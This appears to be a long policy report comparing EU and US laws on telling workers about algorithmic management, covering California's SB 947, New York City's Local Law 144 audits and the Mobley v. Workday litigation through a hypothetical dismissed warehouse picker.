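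Court cases have exposed patterns of this kind. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a case that Italian unions brought against Deliveroo, in which a Bologna court ruled in 2020 that the company's system unlawfully penalised riders. Riders who missed work got less access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider who lost shifts after a strike might suspect retaliation, but would need to know the general rule to see that the system treated strikers, sick riders and unreliable riders alike.

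Spain's Rider Law of 2021, best known for treating delivery riders as employees, also requires employers in every sector to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. A works council at a Spanish warehouse could learn the rule that puts pickers on the dismissal list, but the law does not entitle it to see the list.

German works councils have more power, because an employer needs their agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021 the works council has also been entitled to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, whenever it has to assess AI. An employer that wants to use scoring software therefore has to explain it well enough to get an agreement.

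In France, employers must consult the staff committee on new technology. The committee's opinion does not bind them, but the consultation can still delay a project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend a pilot of new AI tools until the committee had given its opinion. The company had begun the pilot before the consultation was over, and the judge treated it as a first stage of introducing the tools. This was an interim ruling by a lower court, but it suggests that employers can't avoid consultation by calling a system an experiment.

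The Platform Work Directive falls between the Spanish and French approaches. Platforms must consult representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert if the representatives need one. The directive gives representatives detailed information about the systems, but no general right to the records of individual decisions. Couriers can partly fill this gap by asking the platform to send their own data directly to a third party, such as a union. But the union would have records only from couriers who volunteered, and if most of them had a complaint, the system could look worse than it is.

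### Parliament's request to the Commission

Workers outside platforms have no law like the directive. On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on algorithmic management, asking the Commission to propose one for every worker and employer in the EU. Parliament can't propose most EU laws itself, so it attached eleven recommendations for the new law's content.

The recommendations borrow the directive's definitions, which also cover systems that only support decisions. Employers would have to inform workers and their representatives in writing about what the systems do, what data they use and how humans oversee them. Employers would also have to consult before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. Labour inspectors could ask for information, and workers or their representatives could request a review of a whole system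 if they had good reason to suspect bias or faults.

The resolution is stricter than the directive about who makes individual decisions, but weaker about explaining them. It would require a human to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and changes in pay. Read literally, the rule on pay could require a person to approve a weekly bonus that a formula calculates. But the employer would have to explain a decision only on request, and only if software made or "substantially" supported it. A courier protected by the directive would receive written reasons automatically, while the picker would have to ask, and his employer could reply that the score had played only a small part.

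The Commission's answer is likely to come in its planned Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026, the Commission opened a second round of consultation on the Act with unions and employers' organisations. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to present the proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

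A proposal would change nothing for workers straight away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws was five years later. If the new law took as long, countries would have until the end of 2031 to write it into national law, and most might again be late.

### Oxford's eight options

*Regulating AI at Work*, a 2026 policy brief by Adams-Prassl, develops the 2023 blueprint and makes more detailed proposals. Two of its eight options would limit what employers may do with data. They would ban monitoring in certain places and for certain purposes, such as predicting who will join a union, and would stop employers from using workers' consent or their own "legitimate interests" to justify algorithmic management.

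Two more concern individual decisions. The brief keeps the blueprint's ban on fully automated dismissal and requires the human involvement to be meaningful. It would also create a right to accurate decisions. Workers could get written reasons, discuss the facts with someone with the authority to act, and have a mistaken decision corrected. This right would cover decisions that software only supported, so it would help the picker with the broken scanner even if the manager's review had been genuine.

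Under the other four options, employers would inform individuals about the systems they use, give representatives the same information, with more on request, consult those representatives before buying or changing a system, and publish a yearly assessment of its effects. Two details go well beyond current law. First, the notice to individuals would describe the extent of human involvement and the competence and authority of the people involved, which comes close to disclosing who really decides. Second, representatives could obtain machine-readable data about individual workers if those workers consent.

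With that data, a union could find the pattern in the scanners. But the most useful records belong to people who have already been dismissed, and the union may have no way to reach them to get the consent it needs. A law could instead let representatives see such records without names, although people in a small team might still be recognisable.

### Too many notices

In the option on informing individuals, Adams-Prassl warns employers not to overload people with information. But the brief suggests eleven kinds of information, from the weight of each factor to the contact details of the authorities, which an employer would provide during the application, with the job offer and at least once a year afterwards. It would be hard to fit all of this into the "concise" notice that the brief requires.

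Long notices are hard to remember. If the picker receives four pages about software when he starts work, together with a GDPR privacy notice and perhaps an AI Act notice, he probably won't remember the threshold two years later, and he will be no better prepared to contest his dismissal even though the employer told him everything.

At present, workers more often get too little information than too much. Parliament's resolution cites an EU survey in which only 18% of people in work had received a detailed explanation of digital technologies at their workplace, including their rights, and another 16% had heard about the technologies without further details. To avoid overload, employers should give each group the information it can use, as the directive tries to do. Representatives and inspectors should get the full technical description. A worker mostly needs a short notice at the start and,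 after a serious decision, another that names the system, its recommendation and the person who reviewed it.

### Information without power

Critics of disclosure argue that it changes little if workers can't act on what they learn. Veena Dubal, an American legal scholar who studied ride-hailing drivers, argued in 2023 that knowing how an algorithm sets personalised pay would not by itself end the harm, and called for a ban on setting pay this way. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that in ordinary workplaces, unions should be able to bargain over a system's design and introduction, because workers who hear about it shortly before an employer installs it have no real influence over it.

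Disclosure can increase the pressure on workers. A picker who learns that the threshold is 80 items per hour may skip breaks to stay above it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. Knowing more about the rating system would have helped those drivers avoid unsafe rides only if they had learned that refusals carried no penalty.

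But information can also give workers power. The riders in Bologna needed to know the rule before they could challenge it, and the lack of an explanation held back the drivers in the Amsterdam cases for years. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which found that nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If mistakes are that common, a right to reasons and a review would be valuable even to workers without a union.

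The two sides would probably agree about the picker. If his scanner was broken, an explanation could save his job, because the decision was wrong under the warehouse's own rules. If the threshold is too high, he would only learn that from an explanation. Lowering it would take a works council with rights like those in Germany, a strong union, or a legal limit on the pace of work. Disclosure is therefore most useful against errors, discrimination and broken promises, and much less useful against a harsh rule that the employer applies correctly.

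### The employers' case

Employers who oppose further rules can point to laws that already overlap. A company that scores workers with AI must follow the GDPR now and the AI Act from December 2027, along with national labour law. Parliament acknowledges much of this argument in its resolution. It calls on the Commission to avoid duplicating existing laws and to test the effects on small firms, and cites a figure that 64% of small and medium-sized companies consider regulation and paperwork their biggest problem. Littler also warns that the Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment could lead many people to bring claims that they are employees.

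They can also argue that legislators should wait for evidence before adding another law, because the AI Act's duties for employers have not started and nobody knows how well they will work or what gaps they will leave. They see more reason to wait because some algorithmic management helps workers. Adams-Prassl gives the example of BT, a British telecommunications company that designed a system for assigning repair jobs with the engineers who would use it. The system cut costs and still let the engineers influence their schedules.

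Some gaps are already visible in the texts, which weakens the case for waiting. The AI Act won't cover simple rule-based software no matter how long it is in force, and the GDPR was not written to deal with unreasonable targets or shift patterns. The complaint about paperwork is stronger, because a small warehouse could soon owe its pickers notices under three laws with three different definitions. The resolution would not solve this, because it adopts the directive's definitions and leaves the AI Act's in place. One notice that satisfied all three laws would be cheaper for the employer and easier for the picker to read.

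Consulting workers may also be less of a burden than employers fear. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and German managers have decades of practice with works councils, so a company that has never consulted its workers might find it harder.

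## What must employers in the United States tell workers?

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, so what the picker could learn about his dismissal would depend mainly on the state he worked in. California will soon have some of the most detailed rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, six months after regulations under the state's privacy law become mandatory.

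### "Solely" and "primarily"

SB 947's main rules cover discipline and dismissal, but not hiring, pay or schedules. What they require depends on how heavily the employer relied on software. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system (ADS). If it "primarily relies" on one, it must send the employee a notice, describe the data on request, and have a human corroborate the output. These duties don't apply if the employer relies on the system less than that.

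The act also bans a few uses. For example, an employer may not use an ADS to infer a worker's race or religion, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

Under the act, software may supply the main reason for a dismissal as long as a human corroborates it. ABC News (2026), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, misleadingly described the new laws as banning employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The act also doesn't require the worker's consent, although the summary that GovBuddy prints above it mentions such a requirement.

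The picker's software probably counts as an ADS, although it may not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. California's definition includes processes derived from "data analytics". The act excludes calculators, so the warehouse could argue that its software is exempt because items per hour is simple arithmetic, but the software also recommends whom to dismiss. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, opposed the bill partly because this definition could cover a wide range of conventional analytics tools.

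### The picker's dismissal in California

Suppose a California warehouse dismisses the picker in August 2027 for the same three weeks below 80 items per hour. In one of those weeks, he fell below 80 only because his scanner was broken. The company accepts that it relied primarily on the software.

His manager must now corroborate the recommendation. The act lets her use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. She could therefore just check the scanner records to confirm that all three averages were below 80. This would show that the software had calculated correctly, but not that the result was a fair measure of his work. She might never look at the daily figures, which would reveal the problem.

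In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the law firm CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is prudent advice, but it is stricter than the act, which lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

Earlier versions of the bill required more. The version that the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) analysed in April required an independent investigation even when an ADS had only assisted a decision. By June, the bill required one only when the employer had relied primarily on an ADS (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). The final version no longer uses the word "investigation" in this duty.

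If the manager finds out about the scanner, the act protects the picker, because an employer can't use an output that its reviewer considers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But the manager doesn't have to speak to the picker, and the act sets no standard for her training, her time or her power to refuse. The experiments on reviewers described earlier give reason to doubt that she would often find such errors.

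The company must send the notice when it tells the picker about his dismissal. A notice with all four required contents could be as short as this:

> We relied primarily on an automated decision system to decide to end your employment. A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. Ana Ruiz in human resources can give you more information, including about your right to a description of your data. We are not allowed to retaliate against you for using your rights.

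This improves on the letter in the first section, which did not mention the software. But the picker still would not know his score, which system produced it or what the reviewer looked at, so he could not check the company's claim that somebody had corroborated the output.

He could then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data. A reply listing his daily pick rates would immediately show him the effect of the scanner. If the company wrote instead that the system had used "weekly productivity figures from your scanner", he would learn almost nothing, and the company might claim this was enough. The act also sets no deadline for the reply. Under the April version, he could have requested a copy of his data from the last 12 months, the system's output, the corroborating evidence and the vendor's name. Employers objected that this could expose confidential investigations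 and proprietary systems.

A warehouse picker in California may already know the quota they must meet, because a 2021 state law, AB 701, requires employers to give workers a written description of each quota when they are hired. The law also forbids employers to punish a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks or the bathroom.

### The employer classifies itself

The picker gets his notice only if the company decides that it relied "primarily" on the software. The act does not define "primarily", as the Business Software Alliance complained. A company might reasonably ask whether the manager would have dismissed the picker without the list. It might also decide that she relied on her own judgement, because she considered his attendance as well as his score. It would then send no notice, and the picker could not tell whether the company had used software at all.

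SB 947 addresses this, at least once a case begins. If someone shows that an ADS was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules. This burden of proof could matter a great deal. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam won their appeal largely because Uber could not support its description of its human review. The warehouse, which approved 412 of 415 recommendations in the first section's hypothetical figures, would also struggle unless it had records of what its managers did.

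The provision's wording may cause trouble, however, because it applies once someone has shown the use of an ADS in a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern "disciplinary or termination" decisions. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from earlier versions, which also covered platform workers' accounts. A court would probably treat dismissals as included, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but an employer's lawyer could argue otherwise. The provision also covers only alleged breaches of the rules on sole reliance and corroboration, so it may not apply to a case that concerns only a missing notice.

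A larger problem is how anyone would show that the employer used an ADS if the worker received no notice. The picker has a few ways to find evidence:

- He can ask for his personal data under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which has covered workers since January 2023. His file should contain his scores and might show that the software recommended his dismissal. But the CCPA applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds.
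- He can compare notes with other dismissed pickers. If they all lost their jobs after three weeks below 80, a common rule is the likely explanation.
- He can complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, who can investigate. The data should still exist, because California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep ADS data for four years.

The picker would try any of these only if he already suspected that software was involved. He might, since he carries a scanner all day and knows his quota. An office worker would have much less reason to ask if software scored her emails without her knowledge.

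### Five hundred dollars

An employer that breaks the act faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. If the warehouse omitted the notice in all 412 dismissals, and each omission counted as one violation, it would owe $206,000. If the state discovered only one omission in twenty, the warehouse would owe about $10,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

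CDF Labor Law notes that the Labor Commissioner can seek remedies such as reinstatement in addition to the penalty, and the act allows punitive damages and lawyers' fees in civil actions by the authorities. For a picker with a broken scanner, getting his job back would be worth far more than the penalty.

But he can't sue under the act himself. The April version would have let workers and their unions sue, but lawmakers removed this right. Only the Labor Commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. SB 947's effect will therefore depend heavily on how many cases these offices have the staff and interest to pursue.

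### The notice that California dropped

McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, had proposed a broader bill, SB 7, the year before. The legislature passed it in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it in October. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) contains the vetoed version.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts, and within 30 days of hiring for new workers | None |
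| Job applicants | The employer tells them if it will use an ADS in the hiring decision | Not covered |
| List of systems | The employer keeps an up-to-date list | None |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Worker's data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Output the reviewer considers wrong | No specific rule | The employer may not use it |
| Burden of proof | No specific rule | Shifts to the employer once someone shows that an ADS was used |

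SB 7's pre-use notice would have told the picker which kinds of decisions the software affected, what data it used, who had made it and what could happen if he missed his quota. He could later have used the notice to show that the company had such a system. It would not have proved that the software played a part in his own case, but it would have given him a reason to ask. SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer but omits the notice, which would have made it easiest for a worker to reach the point where the burden shifts.

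In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed SB 7's limits on using customer ratings, and wanted to see how well the new privacy regulations worked before adding a law on dismissals. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for the veto on similar grounds, arguing that employers would have to give notice even for simple scheduling software, that workers would get too many notices for them to be useful, and that a small business might not know who had built its software or which factors affected the output.

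The complaint about the volume of notices is reasonable, but it does not apply to the single list of systems in use that SB 7 also required. California could have dropped the individual notices and required employers to show the list to workers or inspectors on request. An investigator could then have quickly found out whether the warehouse had software that scored pickers. Keeping the list current would still take some work, especially for a company that buys many tools with built-in AI features.

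In its letter, the Chamber proposed requiring notices only for high-risk decisions, such as dismissal and discipline, made with little or no human involvement. SB 947 largely matches this proposal because it covers only dismissal and discipline and requires a notice only when an employer relies primarily on an AI system. The Chamber's coalition still opposed the bill in 2026, although its detailed objections were to versions broader than the final one.

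The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, replied that employers could keep using these systems and would only have to add human oversight. It cited a 2025 survey of managers by ResumeBuilder, which sells résumé tools. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. Commercial surveys like this one are weak evidence, and the OECD's figures show how much such results depend on the question asked.

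The federation also described how an automated system can drop drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery service, after delays caused by traffic or a locked gate. Flex drivers are independent contractors, so this example supports the original bill better than the final law, which protects only employees.

### What the privacy regulations add

The California Privacy Protection Agency has issued regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" under the CCPA. Businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. These decisions include hiring, pay, work allocation, promotion, suspension and dismissal, so the regulations cover much more of a manager's job than SB 947 does.

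But the regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which the agency defines as making a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is stricter than SB 947's corroboration test and fairly close to this report's definition of meaningful human review, although it does not mention time.

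A business covered by the regulations must give a notice before it uses the system. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this notice must describe how the system works, which categories of personal information affect its output and how the business uses that output. It must also cover people's rights to access information and to opt out, and the process the business will use for those who opt out. According to the National Law Review, the final regulations no longer require the notice to explain the system's logic, but the business must still explain that logic to anyone who asks.

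Instead of an opt-out, a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider any information the person submits. For the picker, this could be the most useful right in California, because he could tell someone with the power to reinstate him that his scanner was broken, whereas SB 947 doesn't require anyone to hear his explanation.

The two sets of rules cover different versions of the same dismissal.

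| What happened before the dismissal | SB 947 | Privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The software sent the letter and no human looked at it | Illegal | Apply |
| The manager read the score and signed | A breach, because she relied on the score alone | Apply |
| The manager studied other evidence, but the score was the main reason | Corroboration and a notice | Do not apply |
| The manager decided mainly on other evidence | No notice | Do not apply |

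The California Privacy Protection Agency considered and rejected a broader definition that would have included systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. It had heard the objection that employers could escape the rules through nominal human review. The Business Software Alliance argued that California did not need another standard. In its published reasons, the agency defended the narrower definition as a focus on higher-risk uses, those without human involvement.

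This history also shows why SB 947 is not redundant. The regulations would not require notice to a worker whose manager conducts a real review but relies mainly on the score. The dispute is over whether that worker needs notice. He probably does, because even a careful manager can miss an error that only the worker knows about, and the worker can't point it out if he doesn't know about the score. The industry's complaint about complexity is still fair, since one dismissal could fall under several California rules with different definitions and tests.

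The regulations share the main weakness of SB 947 and of the GDPR, since the employer is the first to judge whether they apply.

Another bill, AB 1018, would have gone further. According to the Business Software Alliance's letter, it would have required employers to disclose what role the automated decision system had played in an adverse decision and whether human judgement was involved. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) dates the last action on the bill to 30 August 2026, when it was waiting for a Senate vote.

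### What a union could do with these rules

SB 947 does not apply to workers covered by a union contract if the contract clearly waives the act, sets out wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The act does not define that protection. Local governments objected that the vagueness could bring essential software, such as hospital systems, into contract negotiations.

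A strong union might welcome this because it could exchange the waiver for something more useful than individual notices, such as a monthly list of recommended dismissals showing which ones managers rejected. The act gives nobody a right to that list. A weak union might give up the statutory notice for a promise to "use technology responsibly", leaving its members worse off than workers without a union.

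The privacy rules could help a union prepare for such negotiations. The union could learn from a pre-use notice which system to ask about, and members could each request their own data and pool it, as the Uber and Ola drivers did. If the pooled data showed that pickers with old scanners repeatedly appeared on the dismissal list, the union could demand new scanners or a lower threshold.

### Other states and federal law

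As of December 2026, California's SB 947 and the duties on automated decisions in its privacy regulations are not yet mandatory. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge, under a 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act. The table compares that duty with California's rules.

| Rule | What the employer must tell workers | When the duty starts |
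|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | That it uses AI for these kinds of decisions | 1 January 2026 |
| California civil rights regulations | Nothing about individual decisions, but it must keep ADS data for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | How the system works, before use, and its logic on request | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | That it primarily relied on an ADS to discipline or dismiss the worker | 1 July 2027 |

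The Illinois duty applies even if the employer did not rely "solely" or "primarily" on the system, which makes the duty harder to avoid. But the statute leaves the timing and form of the notice to state regulators. A general statement that a company uses AI in dismissals would not tell the picker whether it used AI in his. His employer might also argue that simple scoring software is not AI.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that covers employment decisions. In 2025 it postponed the law before any of its duties had begun, so the date in the original law no longer applies. New York City has rules on hiring software, and California has a new law on layoffs caused by AI.

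No general federal law requires employers to tell workers that they used software in deciding to dismiss them. Federal discrimination law applies whether a person or a program made the decision, but a worker who doesn't know about the program will find the decision harder to challenge. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject or dismiss someone because of a report from an outside background-check company must first give that person a copy. A score that the employer calculated from its own records would normally fall outside that law.

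On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom criticised President Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules on AI, according to ABC News. Trump had announced a day earlier that leaders of technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

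## Have disclosure duties produced disclosure?

Most rules on management software in Europe and the United States are new or not yet in force, so there are few results to judge. The main exception is New York, where the city has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023 and the state has asked employers about AI in layoffs since 2025. Neither measure has produced much disclosure so far.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

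New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law could have helped the picker when he applied for his job, but it does not cover dismissals.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers under New York City's Local Law 144. The students searched as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

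Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so Wright and colleagues do not conclude that most were breaking it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters see a score beside each CV can decide that the score is one factor among several. It then doesn't have to provide an audit or notice, or tell anyone how it reached that decision.

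A missing audit or notice is not enough to tell whether an employer has complied, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The students found 18 audits among 391 employers. They would have found the same number whether only those 18 employers used software heavily enough to be covered, and so all complied, or 200 were covered and 182 broke the law. A missing notice is especially weak evidence because the rules also let employers notify candidates by post or email, which a student browsing a website would not see.

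It is unlikely that most of the silent employers used no AI. Surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But those surveys count tools that only sort or search CVs, and many of the silent employers may believe that their recruiters make the decisions. The experiments on biased hiring advice described earlier suggest that some of these employers are wrong.

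Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This may be because the tools are fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, and the public would never see the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can exclude some historical data from an audit if it discloses the exclusion.

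### One possible breach, or seventeen

A law that lets employers classify themselves depends on someone checking the classifications. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks.

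The clearest evidence is a comparison in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department found one possible breach among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 in the same group. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

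Complaints were unlikely to make up for this, because applicants who received no notice had little reason to suspect a breach. The city also misrouted some of the complaints it received.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the fines at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe nearly $550,000. But if it had a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be about $5,500, and it might prefer that risk to publishing an audit that rejected applicants could use against it.

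The department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. Another article by Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), reports that the city has investigated proactively since January 2026 and issued its first fines. These claims need confirmation because the article names no employer that paid a fine and gives Connecticut's AI law the number of a Colorado bill.

### Layoffs that nobody blames on AI

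Under the federal WARN Act, large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. Some states have their own versions, and three now use these notices to ask employers about AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the New York and California rules, and Mills describes Connecticut's.

| State | What the employer must disclose | Who receives it | Result by December 2026 |
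|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether the layoffs are related to AI | State labour department | No notice has cited AI |
| Connecticut | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technological change | State labour department | The duty began on 1 October 2026 |
| California (SB 951) | That AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Employees | The duty begins in July 2027 |

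Companies are much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. New York has roughly 6% of American jobs. A proportional share of these cuts would be about 8,500, but no employer there attributed job losses to AI in a layoff notice.

This comparison is rough because some of the announced cuts will happen later, or will be too small or too scattered to require a notice. The AI cuts may also be concentrated in other states. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8,500 and zero, especially since New York has many of the large employers that have to file.

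The employers may be exaggerating in public. Investors would probably rather hear that a company is cutting jobs because of AI than because its sales are falling. Employers may also be understating AI's role to the state, since admitting it could draw attention from politicians and journalists. Or they may think both statements are true. A company that dismisses 200 people to pay for data centres can tell investors that the cuts are part of its AI strategy and tell the state that no AI took over anyone's work.

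New York's question does not specify which meaning applies. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers get clear guidance on what they must report and whether they have to answer at all.

California's law could produce better information because the state must publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement, which researchers could compare with what the same companies tell investors. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would create a similar national public report. But both reports would still depend on employers to identify AI as the cause of displacement.

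### The reason for a layoff and the choice of who goes

AI can be the reason for a layoff, or it can be used to choose who loses their job. If the warehouse buys robots, no longer needs 60 pickers, and dismisses those who joined most recently, AI is the reason for the layoff but plays no part in choosing whom to dismiss. If the warehouse instead loses its biggest customer and dismisses the 60 pickers with the lowest software scores, the company could truthfully answer "no" on New York's form because the lost customer is the reason for the layoff, even though AI determined who was dismissed.

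The layoff duties in all three states concern the reason for a layoff. They would give economists and governments useful figures on how AI affects jobs, but a picker would not learn from them whether a score put him among the 60 laid off. He would need a law on automated decisions to find that out. In California, SB 947 should help from July 2027 if it treats a layoff as a termination and the employer relied primarily on the software.

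Connecticut will have both kinds of duty. Its new act also covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which means that it meaningfully alters the outcome. From 1 October 2027, employers will have to disclose the tool's purpose, its trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. Mills dates only the layoff question and a rule on discrimination claims to October 2026, although Giella's summary could suggest that these notices are already due.

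"Substantial factor" is broader than California's "primarily relies", because a score can change the outcome without being the main reason for it. But as under California's rules, the employer is still the first to judge whether a score meets the standard.

### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can force companies to reveal what they would not publish voluntarily. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large companies use to manage hiring. Every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

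In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, let the main claims continue. American discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin (2024) reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools performed this function by recommending some candidates and turning others away.

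Workday wanted the court to treat software differently from a person who reads CVs. Lin found nothing in the law to support this, because courts in earlier cases had considered what an employer delegated, not how the agent did the work. She also described the gap that Workday's argument would leave if a vendor secretly designed a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers bought it without knowing. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

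The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision. The picker's case would probably depend on who wrote the rule. If the warehouse chose to measure items per hour and set the threshold, the vendor's software only applied the warehouse's criteria. The vendor would look much more like an agent if the criteria for a good picker came from its own model.

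Lin's reasoning is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. But at that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's software rejected anyone or that it discriminates.

### What discovery has revealed

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In this case, discovery has produced more information about who holds the evidence than about how the software treats applicants.

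In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's bias tests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. Workday can therefore tell the press that it tests its products "rigorously" without disclosing the results.

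The ruling may make such secrecy more common. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but applicants may be least likely to see the tests most relevant to them. The protection has limits. PYMNTS, summarising an article by other lawyers, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, which might let the plaintiffs run their own tests.

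The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. According to CDF Labor Law, the judge refused this too, because Workday's contract says that each customer owns its data. Yet when the plaintiffs asked some of those customers directly, the customers told them to ask Workday. The judge did grant one request, ordering the company to hand over the workforce reports it files with the federal government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

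In two filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday defended itself against an age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. To be part of the claim, they must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, because employers have to switch the disputed features on. Workday says the plaintiffs' statements covered 112 employers that had switched them on and nearly 500 that had not.

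If Workday is right, thousands of people joined a lawsuit about software that may never have assessed them. They had little way of knowing, because an application through Workday looks much the same to the applicant whether the features are on or off. Three and a half years into the case, many of them still lack the most basic disclosure, whether a system was used on them.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs got the same rejections or silence from employers with and without the features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected many times. Their results would look bad at both groups of employers even if the software made things worse at one. A fair test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants in each group, but the data obtained in discovery doesn't include applicants' ages.

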